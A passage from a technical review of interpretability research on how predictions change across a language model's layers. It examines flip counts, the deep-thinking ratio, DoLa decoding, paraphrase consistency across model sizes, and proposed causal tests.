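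These results show that updates between layers in mixture-of-experts models carry information about correctness. They don't show that unstable predictions cause or accompany errors, because the detector never converts the states into tokens. A large update can either strengthen the current top token or replace it. The paper also doesn't compare the results with dense models or with a baseline that uses final confidence.

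A direct test would require only a small change to these designs. Researchers could train one detector on final-layer confidence alone and another on that confidence plus the number of flips and the stabilization depth, then compare the two on new questions. None of these studies reports that comparison.

### Flips rise when the input is harder

A model might flip more often because the question is difficult, whether or not its answer is wrong. Support for this comes from experiments with images, which researchers can make harder to read without changing the question. *What do your logits know?* tested Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B, three open-weight models that take images as well as text. For every image, the models had to say in one word whether it contained a certain kind of object.

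The researchers added random noise, motion blur or a glass-like distortion to photographs, and used a tuned lens to follow the probability of "yes" through the layers. The average number of flips between "yes" and "no" rose steadily with the strength of each distortion. In undistorted photographs, it also rose as the object became less prominent. GPT-5 scored prominence from each photograph's labels, without seeing the photograph.

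Under heavy distortion, the probability of "yes" often stayed high through the middle layers and fell only towards the end. In a companion test with computer-generated scenes, strong distortion led the models to answer "no" about objects that were present. Flips and errors can therefore increase together because a degraded image causes both.

This is stronger evidence that flips are related to the difficulty of the input than that they identify wrong answers. The flip counts are averages over many images, pooled across the three models, and the researchers didn't check whether answers with more flips were more often wrong at the same level of distortion. The models were also less confident at the final layer when objects were less prominent, so flips may add no information beyond the final probability.

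### A rule that works in one model can fail in another

Differences between layers could also help to correct errors instead of only detecting them. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) is a method that changes the model's output by subtracting an earlier layer's logits from the final ones. The version that Huang and colleagues tested calculates:

adjusted logits = z_L − α z_m

Here z_L and z_m are the logits at the final layer and the chosen earlier layer, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. The method favours tokens whose logits rise from the earlier layer to the final one, on the assumption that factual knowledge enters the prediction late.

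This assumption puts the right answer at a disadvantage if the earlier layer already gives it a high probability. Suppose "7" is correct and its probability falls from .90 at the earlier layer to .85 at the final layer, while "8" rises from .05 to .10. Using the logarithms of these probabilities as logits and α = 1, "7" gets an adjusted score of −0.06 and "8" gets 0.69, so the method would choose "8" because its probability rose, even though "7" is still much more likely at the final layer.

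The best settings therefore depend on how the right token rises in a particular model. Huang and colleagues tried 24 settings on 200 confident wrong answers and 200 confident right ones. In two of the settings reported for both models, the results were very different:

| Setting | Mistral-7B, errors corrected | Mistral-7B, right answers kept | Qwen3-8B, errors corrected | Qwen3-8B, right answers kept |
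|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer before the last, unscaled logits, α = 0.2 | 0.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Two layers before the last, normalized logits, α = 0.5 | 3.5% | 88.5% | 4.0% | 55.5% |

The setting in the first row barely changed Mistral-7B's right answers but caused Qwen3-8B to lose 99% of its right answers. Logit scale is a likely reason. With normalized logits at the same layer and strength, Qwen3-8B kept all its right answers, but the method corrected only 2% of its errors.

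The most effective setting reported for Mistral-7B used layer 20 and corrected 11% of errors but lost 8% of right answers. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa removed 8.3% of confident errors and kept 97.1% of right answers. A method that depends on differences between layers therefore needs new settings for each model, and even then it corrected few confident errors in these three models.

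## In long reasoning, is late revision error or effort?

When a model writes out a long solution before answering, late revision tends to go with correct answers, the opposite of the weak pattern in short solutions. Chen and colleagues measured the share of tokens in each response whose predictions settle only in about the last 15% of the layers. They found that responses with a larger share were more often correct, and they take this as a sign that the model was working harder. The pattern appears in most of the settings they tested. But the published correlations may overstate its strength for individual responses, and brevity or confidence could explain part of it.

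### The deep-thinking ratio

Two papers had already used differences between layers as a sign of reasoning. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between several late layers and the final one, and treats high values as a sign of deep reasoning and low values as a sign of shallow pattern matching. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, use early layers instead. Their method has the model draft several versions of its next reasoning step, then picks the one with the best combination of low perplexity and high divergence.

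Chen and colleagues count tokens instead of averaging divergences. For a response of T tokens from a model with L layers, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find each token's settling depth with the logit lens and a threshold of 0.5.
2. Call the token a deep-thinking token if its settling depth is at least 85% of L, rounded up to a whole layer.
3. Divide the number of deep-thinking tokens by T.

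deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with settling depth ≥ ⌈0.85 L⌉) / T

A token counts if it settles at layers 31 to 36 in gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, or at layers 21 to 24 in gpt-oss-20b, which has 24. The "7" in the six-layer example would not count, because it settles at layer 2.

Chen and colleagues plotted the layer at which each token settled in one answer by gpt-oss-120b to a science question. Function words such as "and" and "is" settled early, as did fixed parts of the answer format. Tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late, as did the answers "13" and "(D)". Later occurrences of "13" settled at progressively earlier layers, which is consistent with the model working out the number once and then copying it.

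### The published correlations

The main experiment covered eight model variants. Six came from running gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a dense Llama model trained on solutions generated by R1. The models answered questions from three mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

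Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model variant and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the responses by deep-thinking ratio, divided them into five equal bins and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy in each bin. They did the same for response length and for several measures of confidence. The best confidence measure was self-certainty, which measures how far the final-layer predictions are from a uniform distribution.

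Across the 32 combinations, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio, 0.605 for self-certainty and −0.594 for length. The table gives these averages for each model. Its last column reverses the sign for length, so a positive value means shorter responses were more often right.

| Model | Combinations | Deep-thinking ratio | Self-certainty | Shortness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
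| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 4 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The ratio correlated positively in 30 of the 32 combinations. Both exceptions were on AIME 2024, with correlations of −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.19 for gpt-oss-20b at the medium level.

The ratio's advantage over the other measures is less consistent. In three of the four models, shortness predicted accuracy better than the ratio did. The ratio's lead over self-certainty comes almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1-70B on GPQA-Diamond and gpt-oss-20b at the low level on HMMT, where self-certainty had correlations of about −0.5. Without those two cases, both measures have an average correlation of 0.68.

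The gap between the two sizes of gpt-oss also comes mostly from one reasoning level:

| Reasoning level | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| High | 0.88 | 0.83 |

At the high level, the ratio works almost as well in the smaller model as in the larger one. There is no obvious reason why it should fail only at the medium level, so the overall averages of 0.82 and 0.58 are weak evidence that late settling means less in smaller models.

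### What five bins can hide

Averaging accuracy within bins can turn a weak relationship into a perfect correlation. Suppose accuracy in the five bins is 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84%. These points lie on a straight line, so the correlation across bins is 1. But across individual responses, the correlation between bin number and correctness is only 0.07. A user would learn very little from a single response's ratio about whether that response is correct.

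Five unrelated points can also show a correlation beyond 0.8 in either direction by chance, about one time in ten. But 30 of the 32 correlations are positive, which is very unlikely to be chance, even though the combinations share models and questions. The individual values are less reliable. For gpt-oss-120b at the medium level on HMMT, the correlation is 0.94 in the main results and 0.90 in an appendix.

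*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives an idea of how large such correlations are without bins. It tests TokenProbe, a confidence-based score, on five reasoning models with up to about 9 billion parameters. The score's correlation with accuracy, apparently across individual responses, was between 0.20 and 0.37. The deep-thinking ratio is a different measure, so its correlation could be higher or lower.

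Question difficulty is another problem, because each bin mixes responses to different questions. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly, with a ratio of 20%, and always fails a hard one, with a ratio of 14%. Pooling the two questions gives a perfect correlation between ratio and accuracy, although the ratio doesn't help predict which response to a given question is right.

### Brevity and confidence

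The ratio has response length in its denominator, so a long response with many routine words gets a low ratio however much work it contains. Chen and colleagues print two solutions by gpt-oss-120b to the same AIME geometry problem:

| | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27,724 | 3,725 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Deep-thinking tokens | about 3,850 | about 710 |

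The wrong solution has a lower ratio of late-settling (deep-thinking) tokens than the right one, but more than five times as many in total. It ends with the model giving up and guessing 207, when the answer is 293. If late settling is effort, the model made much more total effort when it failed.

The lower ratios of gpt-oss-120b at higher reasoning levels fit this too, because the model was more accurate at those levels. The ratio therefore can't measure total effort. Chen and colleagues don't report whether it still predicts accuracy among responses of similar length.

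Confidence could also raise the ratio, because a sharp final distribution is harder for earlier layers to match. In the six-layer example, the prediction after layer 1 gives "7", "8" and "the" probabilities of .10, .20 and .70, and the final probabilities are .90, .08 and .02. The divergence is .58 bits, so the token has not settled. If the final probabilities had been a flatter .45, .35 and .20, the divergence from the same early prediction would have been only .21 bits, and the token would have settled at layer 1, where the top prediction is "the".

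By this measure, a low-confidence token can therefore settle early and a high-confidence token can settle late. Since high-confidence responses are more often right, this alone could produce a positive correlation between the ratio and accuracy. The size of this effect with a real vocabulary is unknown. Chen and colleagues compare the ratio with confidence measures but don't test whether it adds anything to them.

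### How much depends on the settings?

Chen and colleagues tested other settings on gpt-oss-20b at the high reasoning level, using GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy rose less clearly with the ratio when the settling threshold was 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the trend was again clearly positive at 0.75. The trend also stayed positive when they moved the depth cutoff between 80% and 95% of the layers. This was a favourable case to test, because the correlation was already 0.96 with the original settings, the fourth highest of all 32.

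They report that a lower depth cutoff reduces the ratio. But under their definition, lowering the cutoff from 85% to 80% makes more layers count as late, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. Either their description of the cutoff or the labels on the plot must be wrong.

The choice of distance has a larger effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence made the correlation negative for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, but on HMMT the correlation was positive, at 0.41. Chen and colleagues also tried the cosine distance between hidden states, which doesn't use the vocabulary. The correlation was 0.63 on AIME 2025 and 0.17 on HMMT, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Jensen–Shannon version in the same test. The result therefore depends partly on how the lens converts hidden states into probabilities.

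The printed formula for that conversion omits the model's final normalization. If the software omits it too, the logits grow with the norm of the hidden state, which usually increases with depth. Early predictions would then be artificially flat and late ones artificially sharp, and tokens would settle at different layers than with the ordinary logit lens. If only the printed formula omits it, the results are unaffected.

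*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) included the normalization and used the strict settling rule, under which every later layer must also stay within the threshold. It kept the threshold of 0.5 and the 85% cutoff. Its three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, were all trained on R1's solutions and tested on mathematics, programming, logic and common-sense questions.

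Deep-thinking tokens made up 46–76% of tokens in these models, compared with 14% and 19% in the two geometry solutions. Most were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". In the answer that Chen and colleagues plotted, these kinds of tokens settled early. Yauw and colleagues conclude that the measure picks out too many tokens to be useful on its own.

Two things could account for much of this disagreement. First, the logit lens often can't decode the final token before the last layers, especially in Qwen models, so a strict rule will label most tokens as late regardless of what the model is computing. Second, commas and function words are the most common tokens in any text, so if half to three quarters of all tokens count as late, they will likely be the most common late tokens too. A fairer test would compare the share of commas that settle late with the share of calculated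 numbers that do.

Yauw and colleagues also looked for tokens whose final hidden states were unusually informative about the right answer. These made up only 1–3% of tokens and were often words like "So", "Wait" and "First". Between 63% and 94% of them settled late, depending on the model and subject, compared with 46–76% of all tokens. This gives the effort interpretation some support, but less than the first range alone would suggest.

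They did not test whether responses with a higher ratio were more often right, so their work challenges the interpretation of the ratio but does not contradict its correlation with accuracy. No one seems to have independently replicated that correlation yet.

### Using the ratio to choose responses

Think@n, a practical use of the ratio, avoids the problem of question difficulty because it compares only responses to the same question. It starts 48 responses to a question and computes each one's ratio from its first 50 tokens. It then stops the half with the lowest ratios, finishes the other half and takes the majority answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

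| Method | gpt-oss-120b, medium level | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average single response | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Vote over all 48 responses | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Vote over the shortest half | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Vote over the half with the highest self-certainty | 83.2% | 77.1% |
| Vote over the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio (Think@n) | 85.7% | 79.9% |

Think@n was slightly more accurate than voting over all the responses and used 48–50% fewer tokens. Most of the saving doesn't depend on the ratio, because any rule that drops half the responses after 50 tokens saves about half the computation. Selection by self-certainty saved about as much. The main comparison doesn't include a vote over 24 randomly chosen responses, which is the natural control for testing whether the ratio chooses a better half than chance would.

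The gains are also small for tests of this size. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, Think@n scored 94.7% and the full vote scored 92.7%. But a second table lists the full vote's score as 90.0%, so the two published baseline scores differ by more than the gain.

Computing the ratio from only 50 tokens is hard to reconcile with the idea that it measures effort on difficult steps. In the two printed geometry solutions, the model mostly restates the problem in its first 50 tokens and calculates almost nothing. The difference between ratios of 14% and 19% is only two or three tokens out of 50. Yet selecting responses by the ratio over their first 50 tokens gave 94.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 92.0–92.7% for prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens and 94.0% for whole responses. If the short prefix does help, the ratio may reflect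 how a response is set up, such as whether it goes straight to the specifics of the problem.

### Effort and doubt without a lens

Better evidence for the effort interpretation comes from a method that doesn't decode hidden states into tokens. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, object that the deep-thinking ratio reduces a whole response to one number and treats each token separately. They divide the written reasoning into steps and measure how much each step's internal structure changes from layer to layer. At every layer, they calculate the dot product between the hidden states of each pair of tokens in the step. This gives a table of similarities, which they center and compare with the next layer's table:

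energy of a step = Σ_l (1 − cosine similarity between the tables at layers l and l + 1)

A step has high energy if the relationships between its tokens keep changing through many layers. In tests of Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-4B on six sets of mathematics, common-sense and multi-step factual questions, wrong solutions tended to have lower energy than right ones at certain steps, especially when the model checked or combined its results near the end. Right and wrong solutions had similar energy at the early steps where Llama retrieved facts.

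This agrees with the idea that models do less work in solutions that fail, and lens errors can't explain it. Wei, Wu and colleagues stress that it is only a correlation. Their measure also adds up changes over all layers, so it doesn't show that the difference is in the late layers. Which steps were demanding also varied by model, since the last type of step often had the highest energy in Gemma and Llama but the lowest in Phi-4-mini.

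*From Stories to Features* (2026) measures doubt separately, using features, which are directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts. It follows them through Qwen3-8B's reasoning at layer 18, halfway through the model. On GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, features related to uncertainty started at similar levels in right and wrong solutions. They then stayed lower in the right solutions and dropped sharply near the end, when the model became confident, but stayed high to the end in the wrong ones.

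In the same analysis, correct solutions were more strongly associated with keeping track of intermediate results, and incorrect ones with planning, "slow thinking" and admitting not knowing. A model can therefore show signs of long deliberation because it is stuck.

### Why long and short answers can differ

The results for long and short answers can both be true because they compare different things. In a short answer, researchers look at one token that always has the same role, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The model has to work out the answer at that token each time, so a longer delay than usual may mean that several options remain close in probability. In a long solution, the ratio covers tokens with very different roles, and it rises when more of them require a calculation.

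Suppose that the results of calculations always settle late, and that routine words settle early unless the model is uncertain. A correct solution has 200 tokens, of which 40 are results, so its ratio of late-settling tokens is 20%. A wrong solution also has 40 results, but the model is more uncertain and writes 400 tokens, of which another 20 settle late. Its ratio is 60 in 400, or 15%. Uncertainty delays some tokens, as it does in short answers, but the extra routine words lower the ratio by more than the delays raise it.

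The two lines of research also define "late" differently. The studies of short answers mostly use stabilization depth, while the deep-thinking ratio uses settling depth with a loose threshold. If "7" and "8" stay nearly tied and the top prediction keeps switching between them until the last layer, the same token can have a late stabilization depth and an early settling depth.

To separate effort from doubt, researchers could compare tokens that play the same role in long solutions, such as the number after each "=". They would need to mark each number right or wrong, then compare right and wrong numbers matched on the difficulty of the calculation and the model's final confidence. If the wrong numbers still settled in later layers, late revision would be a sign of doubt in long solutions too, even though solutions with more late-settling tokens are more often right.

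## Are smaller models less reliable because their layers disagree?

Researchers have not shown that disagreement between layers' predictions makes smaller models less reliable. Within a model family, smaller models usually give less consistent answers, largely because they are less accurate. There is almost no direct evidence that their intermediate predictions disagree more, and nobody seems to have tested whether such disagreement causes inconsistent answers.

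### Do smaller models give less consistent answers?

The most detailed evidence comes from testing models on reworded questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four tests, then discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or changed the question's meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92–98% of pairs, depending on the test. The researchers tested 13 models, including six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used deterministic decoding, so differences between answers did not come from random sampling.

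The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across all wordings. A result is either right or wrong in mathematics, but can also be "not attempted" in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives results with and without thinking, the mode in which Qwen3 writes long reasoning before it answers.

| Qwen3 model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mismatch | GSM8K accuracy, thinking | GSM8K mismatch, thinking | SimpleQA mismatch | SimpleQA mismatch, thinking |
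|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 17.7% | 84.0% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 83.1% | 11.4% | 90.5% | 7.2% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 95.2% | 3.8% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8B | 93.2% | 4.8% | 95.9% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14B | 94.6% | 3.3% | 95.5% | 3.1% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32B | 94.2% | 4.1% | 95.4% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

On GSM8K, the largest model's mismatch rate was less than a quarter of the smallest model's. Larger models also gave more consistent numbers. When the models answered without thinking, two random wordings of the same problem produced different numbers 42% of the time in the 0.6B model and 11% in the 32B model. Mismatch also fell with size on the other mathematics test, MATH-500, and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

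Much of this improvement follows from accuracy. A model that is nearly always right has little room to be inconsistent. If a model's result on the original wording told us nothing about its majority result, the expected mismatch would be:

expected mismatch = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy on the original wording and q is the accuracy of the majority result. For the 0.6B model, p is .627 and q is .603, which give an expected rate of 47%. For the 32B model, p is .942 and q is .924, which give an expected rate of 12.5%. The observed rates are 37% and 33% of the expected rates, so the two models are about equally consistent by this standard.

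The results with thinking enabled support the same interpretation. The 0.6B model with thinking was about as accurate as the 1.7B model without it, and their mismatch rates were also close, at 12.5% and 11.4%.

The trend does not hold on SimpleQA, where no Qwen3 model answered more than 5% of questions correctly. Without thinking, the 0.6B model had the lowest mismatch rate because it declined to answer 90% of the original questions, and repeatedly giving no answer counts as consistent. With thinking, it declined only 38%, and its mismatch rate rose to 28.4%, the highest in the table.

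Size also predicts mismatch rates poorly across families. On GSM8K, the mismatch rates of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 4.8% for Qwen3-8B to 22.3% for Mistral-7B, a wider range than across all six Qwen3 sizes. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested how often seven models changed their answers when given counterarguments. Larger models did so less often within a family, but size did not predict the rate across families.

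### Does a larger model reach its answer more directly?

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, found that larger models moved towards their final answers more quickly and consistently. They gave models with 1 to 70 billion parameters 50 multiple-choice mathematics problems and split each written solution into steps. After each step, they measured how far the model was from each option:

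distance to option c = p(c | question and steps so far)^(−1/n)

The exponent adjusts for the option's length, which is n tokens. A step counted as consistent if the option nearest to it was also the nearest at the end. Consistency rose with model size, and accuracy rose from 15.8% to 84.4%. The problems have five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The smallest model did no better than that and may have had no answer to move towards.

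These steps are pieces of text, not layers, and the distances come from the model's final output. A model's answer could change between sentences while its layers agreed at every token, or stay the same while they disagreed.

In Llama-3.1-70B, wrong solutions usually approached a wrong option earlier than right solutions approached the right one, so moving quickly towards an answer was not a sign of success. Yet the steps of wrong solutions agreed less often with their own final answers.

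### Do the layers of smaller models disagree more?

Answering this would require counting flips in several sizes of one model family, with the same questions and equally good lenses, and no one seems to have done that. The nearest evidence is indirect. The early-exit score that Wei and colleagues calculated mostly rises with size within families, and the readings of their smallest model, Mamba-130M, fluctuate widely from layer to layer. However, the score measures the similarity of logits rather than counting flips, and Mamba-130M is a single model of an unusual design.

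Bau Lab's *Evolution of LLM Stages* reports that, with the logit lens, smaller models repeated the input token as their prediction in the early layers, but larger models did not. The researchers were unsure whether the models or the lens caused this. Such repetition would lower a small model's flip count, because the top token would stay the same for many layers. A small model could then misleadingly look more stable than a large one, even though its early layers had not settled on a next token.

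The fit between a model's states and its unembedding may also vary with size. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu tested whether distances between a layer's states aligned better with the directions the unembedding reads than with random directions, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did in the intermediate layers, but models whose states have 1,024 numbers or fewer progressively lost this alignment. The logit lens might therefore fit small models worse, but it also diverges more from trained lenses in some larger models, so the net effect on a flip count is unknown.

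### GPT-2 and its distilled version

Comparing a model with a smaller copy of itself removes many differences in training. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with DistilGPT-2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters). Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. DistilGPT-2 started as a copy of every other GPT-2 layer, and its states have the same width as GPT-2's.

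They applied the logit lens to 1,000 short stories and measured how often the top-ranked token at each layer was the actual next token. The table pairs layers at roughly the same relative depth, with layers numbered from zero.

| DistilGPT-2 layer | GPT-2 layer | DistilGPT-2's lead, percentage points | DistilGPT-2's accuracy as a multiple of GPT-2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.10 |
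| 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.6 | 0.97 |

The smaller model is ahead at every layer except the last. Part of this lead may come from the pairing, which rounds GPT-2's layer number down. If the readings come after each layer, DistilGPT-2's layer 4 is five sixths of the way through the model, but GPT-2's layer 8 is only three quarters of the way. Still, these figures are no evidence that the smaller model's intermediate predictions are worse. The paper says they are worse when layers with the same number are paired, but its ratio of 3.95 for layer 4 means that DistilGPT-2 was almost four times as accurate there.

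DistilGPT-2 is nevertheless less reliable than GPT-2. Its perplexity on the stories was 52% higher, and it failed badly on one of two simple tasks. In that task, the model has to complete a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with the other person's name. GPT-2 preferred the right name, here "Anna", in 94.8% of cases, and DistilGPT-2 in only 35.2%. The gap was smaller on the other task, which asks for a year later than a given one. GPT-2 was right in 94.0% of cases there, and DistilGPT-2 in 87.3%.

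A score of 35.2% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so DistilGPT-2 tended to pick the wrong one. This looks more like a bias than indecision. The model may favour names that appear twice, a possibility that Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention but did not test. They also did not track the two names through the layers, so the prediction might still have flipped between layers.

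They attribute the failure to missing layers, because 19 of the 24 attention heads that GPT-2 uses for this task are in layers 6 to 11. That explanation is incomplete, since DistilGPT-2 started with copies of some of those upper layers. On the year task, one of its heads in layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as GPT-2's comparison head in layer 9 (average correlation 0.945). So a model with fewer layers can lose one ability while keeping another almost intact.

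### Does disagreement cause the errors?

The experiment closest to testing the causal claim compares a model's intermediate-layer predictions for two wordings of the same problem. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that differ only in the characters' names or in number format, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". They counted a failure when a model solved the original but not the variant. They used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the model's top-1 token differed between the two versions.

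| Model | Layers | Failures | First divergence, failures | First divergence, other pairs | Answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 45.1% | layer 9.1 | layer 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 33.5% | layer 13.0 | layer 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28.8% | layer 17.2 | layer 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

The two versions diverged about two layers earlier when the model failed. This difference predicted failures only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.61. Han and colleagues also calculated the share of layers after the first divergence where the gap between the two versions widened. This share predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.68 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B.

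Both measures compare two runs at the same layer, so they don't capture disagreement between layers. The runs can diverge at layer 9 even if neither changes its top token again, and they can switch to the same new top token at every layer without ever diverging.

The failure rates are surprisingly high. Changing number formats alone made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 39.6% of problems. When Faghih and colleagues reworded whole GSM8K questions, the same model's accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 84.8% on average. Some of the failures may therefore come from the software extracting answers incorrectly.

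Han and colleagues tried activation patching on 60 failures per model. One layer at a time, they took the tokens that differed from the original problem, replaced their states with those from the original, and checked whether this restored the right answer. It usually did in Llama-3-8B but almost never in Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that failures are local to a few layers in Llama-3-8B and spread out in the other two models. All three models are similar in size, so scale does not explain the difference.

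Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0 out of 60 is doubtful, because restoring every changed token after the first layer almost recreates the original problem and should usually bring back the original answer. The patch may not have covered all the relevant positions. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can also shift the later tokens, which makes it harder to match positions between the versions.

In a different test, switching off a single feed-forward sublayer restored the right answer in 29 of the 60 Qwen2.5-7B failures and 21 of the 60 Mistral-7B failures. Some of these recoveries could be luck, because there were about 30 layers to try for each problem.

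Even when patching works at a layer, researchers may not be able to repair the failure there. The most successful repair Han and colleagues tried, adding a fixed correction to the states, repaired 12.2% of failures in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports similar limits for sign errors in mathematics. Editing one layer of Llama-3.3-70B changed the sign in 32 of 204 cases, the most for any model tested. In another model, editing the best single layer changed 6 of 223 cases, but editing two layers together changed 62 of 185 in one type of problem and 69 of 91 in another. How far a failure spreads across layers varies by model, but these results don't establish a trend with size.

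### Agreement can accompany failure

Agreement inside models is not always a good sign. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal states of 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems. They used centered kernel alignment, which is high when problems that have similar states in one model also have similar states in the other, even if the two models' states have different coordinates.

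Across 14 of these models, the average similarity was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed a similar gap. The gap was clear for science questions and common misconceptions, negligible for everyday situations, and reversed for GSM8K, where similarity was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Similarity was also higher for untrained models with random weights (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612).

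Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over hard problems, so the states depend more on the input and less on what each model has learned. Their evidence is a correlation. They compared different models rather than layers within one model, but the same caution applies to layers, which can agree because they do little.

### Other explanations

Suppose that someone did find more flips in smaller models. At least four other explanations could account for both the flips and the errors:

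- Smaller models know less, so their leading candidates are closer together. If each layer moves the gap between "7" and "8" by up to 0.3 logits in either direction, a gap of 0.1 can reverse but a gap of 1.0 cannot reverse in one step. The two models' layers would be equally noisy, and the difference would lie in what they know.
- The same question is harder for a smaller model, and difficulty alone can raise the number of flips, as the degraded images in *What do your logits know?* showed.
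- The lens may fit one size better than another. Pettyjohn and colleagues suspect that a lens's quality depends mainly on the model's own representations, so training every lens on the same text wouldn't guarantee equal quality.
- Smaller models usually have fewer layers. This limits both how often a prediction can flip and how many steps of computation the model can perform.

### A test that could decide

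The Pythia models are good candidates for a test that separates these explanations. They share an architecture and training data, and *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) lists published tuned lenses for several sizes. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32, so comparing models within each pair would hold depth constant. These are base models of modest ability, so the questions should be simple and have one-token answers.

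Each question would need about ten wordings. For each model, researchers would choose a set of questions on which it answers, say, 60% of the original wordings correctly, then measure its consistency on the other wordings. Models matched for accuracy in this way could still differ in consistency. One model might answer the same 60% of questions correctly in every wording, while another answers each question correctly in 60% of its wordings.

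Each model would have its own tuned lens, retrained with several random seeds, and the researchers would check the results with the logit lens. They would count flips between the permitted answers and estimate how flips relate to errors:

log-odds of a wrong answer = a + b · size + c · final confidence + d · flips

If flips explain why smaller models make more errors, b should move towards zero when the equation includes them. The researchers should fit the equation both with and without final confidence. If they leave it out, flips may predict errors only because they reflect how close the candidates are. If they include it, they could hide a real effect, because disagreement between layers might cause errors by lowering final confidence.

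Only an intervention can show that the flips themselves matter. For a question with two leading answers, let m_l be the gap between their logits in the lens reading at layer l, and let u_l be the direction in the state that changes this gap. Leaving out normalization, researchers can set the gap to any target m*:

edited h_l = h_l + ((m* − m_l) / ‖u_l‖²) u_l

Suppose the gap between "7" and "8" over five layers is 0.2, −0.5, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.8, so the lead changes four times. Researchers could run the model again and set the gaps to 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, which keeps the same start and end but removes the lead changes. The remaining layers would then run normally. Edits of the same size in random directions would again serve as the control.

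If removing the reversals made the smaller model more accurate and more consistent across wordings, disagreement between layers would be a cause of its unreliability. Adding reversals to the larger model should then make it less reliable. If neither edit had more effect than random edits, the reversals would more likely be a by-product of the model giving competing answers similar probabilities.
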